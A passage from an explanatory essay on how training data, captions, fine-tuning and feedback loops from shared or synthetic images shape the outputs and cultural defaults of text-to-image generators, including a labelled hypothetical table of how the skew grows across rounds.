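To reach 5% and 9.6% in the larger sets, the researchers repeated some of the unsafe pictures. The rows with 96,000 unsafe pictures use the same pictures, but these had a much larger effect in the smaller collection. When both collections were 1.2% unsafe, the difference in effect was not statistically significant. So for a fixed amount of training, the proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than the number. If culture works the same way, adding 10,000 pictures of Moroccan kitchens would have less effect in a larger collection.

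Unlike the gender studies, this design shows that the data caused the difference. The size of the effect depends on the prompt. Nine in ten of the test prompts were written to elicit unsafe output, and for those, the output was unsafe 28.2% of the time with the 5% dose and 18.3% with none. For harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the dose.

With the study's mix of prompts, removing the unsafe pictures from the 5% set therefore lowers the unsafe share by about 9 points. If only one in ten users asked for something unsafe, the same figures imply a fall of about 0.8 points. The measured effect of the data would be less than a tenth as large, even with the same generators and data.

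The comparison with culture is limited because a picture of a wedding has to show some kind of wedding, while a picture of a park bench doesn't need to contain any violence. Changing the mix of training pictures could therefore affect neutral prompts about culture much more than it affected harmless prompts in this study.

Even with no flagged pictures in training, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. A stricter filter, which removed every picture flagged by any of four programs, lowered the figure only to 13.6%. The researchers suggest that a generator can combine harmless elements into an unsafe scene. A generator might similarly draw a Western wedding without having seen one, by combining churches, suits and white dresses from other pictures.

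Other parts of the system also mattered. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings reduced the 16.6% to 9.6%, but fine-tuning raised it to 25.3%, even though all the added pictures were safe. The researchers suggest this happened because the fine-tuned generator drew more realistically. Someone who tested only the finished product could easily have blamed the original training pictures for an effect of later training.

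Developers can also vary the captions in the training data separately. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* that changing the distribution of computer-written training captions significantly shifted the bias of the finished model. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the study altered the gender distribution in the captions. The finding supports the view that what captions mention affects the model's defaults, but again for gender and not for culture.

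### When shared pictures become training data

These experiments treat the training data and the users as separate, which is reasonable for one generator at one time. But over several versions of a product, users help create the data. For example, someone types "a wedding", keeps one of the results and posts it online. A developer later collects the picture from the web and uses it to train a new generator. If the caption is still "a wedding", the picture strengthens the association between the word "wedding" and the kind of wedding the person chose.

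*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes this as a continuous loop in which people's choices produce training data and the resulting models influence what people prefer next. *Technohybridism* (2026), which is about language, adds that the social part of the loop can have effects without retraining. The same point applies to pictures. If people see mostly white gowns in generated pictures, they may start to ask for white gowns, even if no developer trains on those pictures.

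Developers also deliberately train generators on generated pictures. *MONET* (2026) describes an open generator whose training data was 75% synthetic. The main training sets in *No Safe Dose* consisted entirely of pictures from generators such as FLUX and Midjourney. A new generator can therefore inherit an older one's defaults without anyone posting pictures online.

Another invented example shows how selection could increase the skew. A generator draws Western weddings 80% of the time for prompts that name no place, and each new generator reproduces the mix in its training set exactly. Users are twice as likely to share a Western wedding as any other kind.

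| Training set for each new generator | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only shared pictures | 80% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Half shared pictures, half original photographs | 80% | 84% | 86% | 86% |

If users had no preference, the share would stay at 80% in both rows. The loop changes the share only when something else drives it, such as selection by users or a generator that exaggerates its data. The loop can also reduce the share. If users were half as likely to share a picture of a Western wedding as one of any other wedding, the Western share from a generator trained only on shared pictures would fall from 80% to 33% in three rounds.

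The original photographs limit the change, and research on model collapse is consistent with this. Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models learn from the output of earlier models. *Technohybridism* cites a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that indiscriminate training on such output makes the rarest parts of the original data disappear. It also cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding generated data to it. *Model Collapse* (2026), an essay on art and AI, describes similar experiments with image generators, in which the pictures became visibly noisier with each round.

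These studies concern quality and variety in general, and none of them measured which cultures disappear from the images first. Customs that are rare in the training pictures seem most at risk. Developers would notice a visible decline in quality, but unusual weddings could gradually disappear while the pictures still looked excellent.

Training data can also reflect the choices of earlier users. A collection gathered before image generators became popular contains few AI-generated pictures. A newer one may contain many, and an audit would count them all as training data, even those that are there because earlier users requested them and chose to share them.
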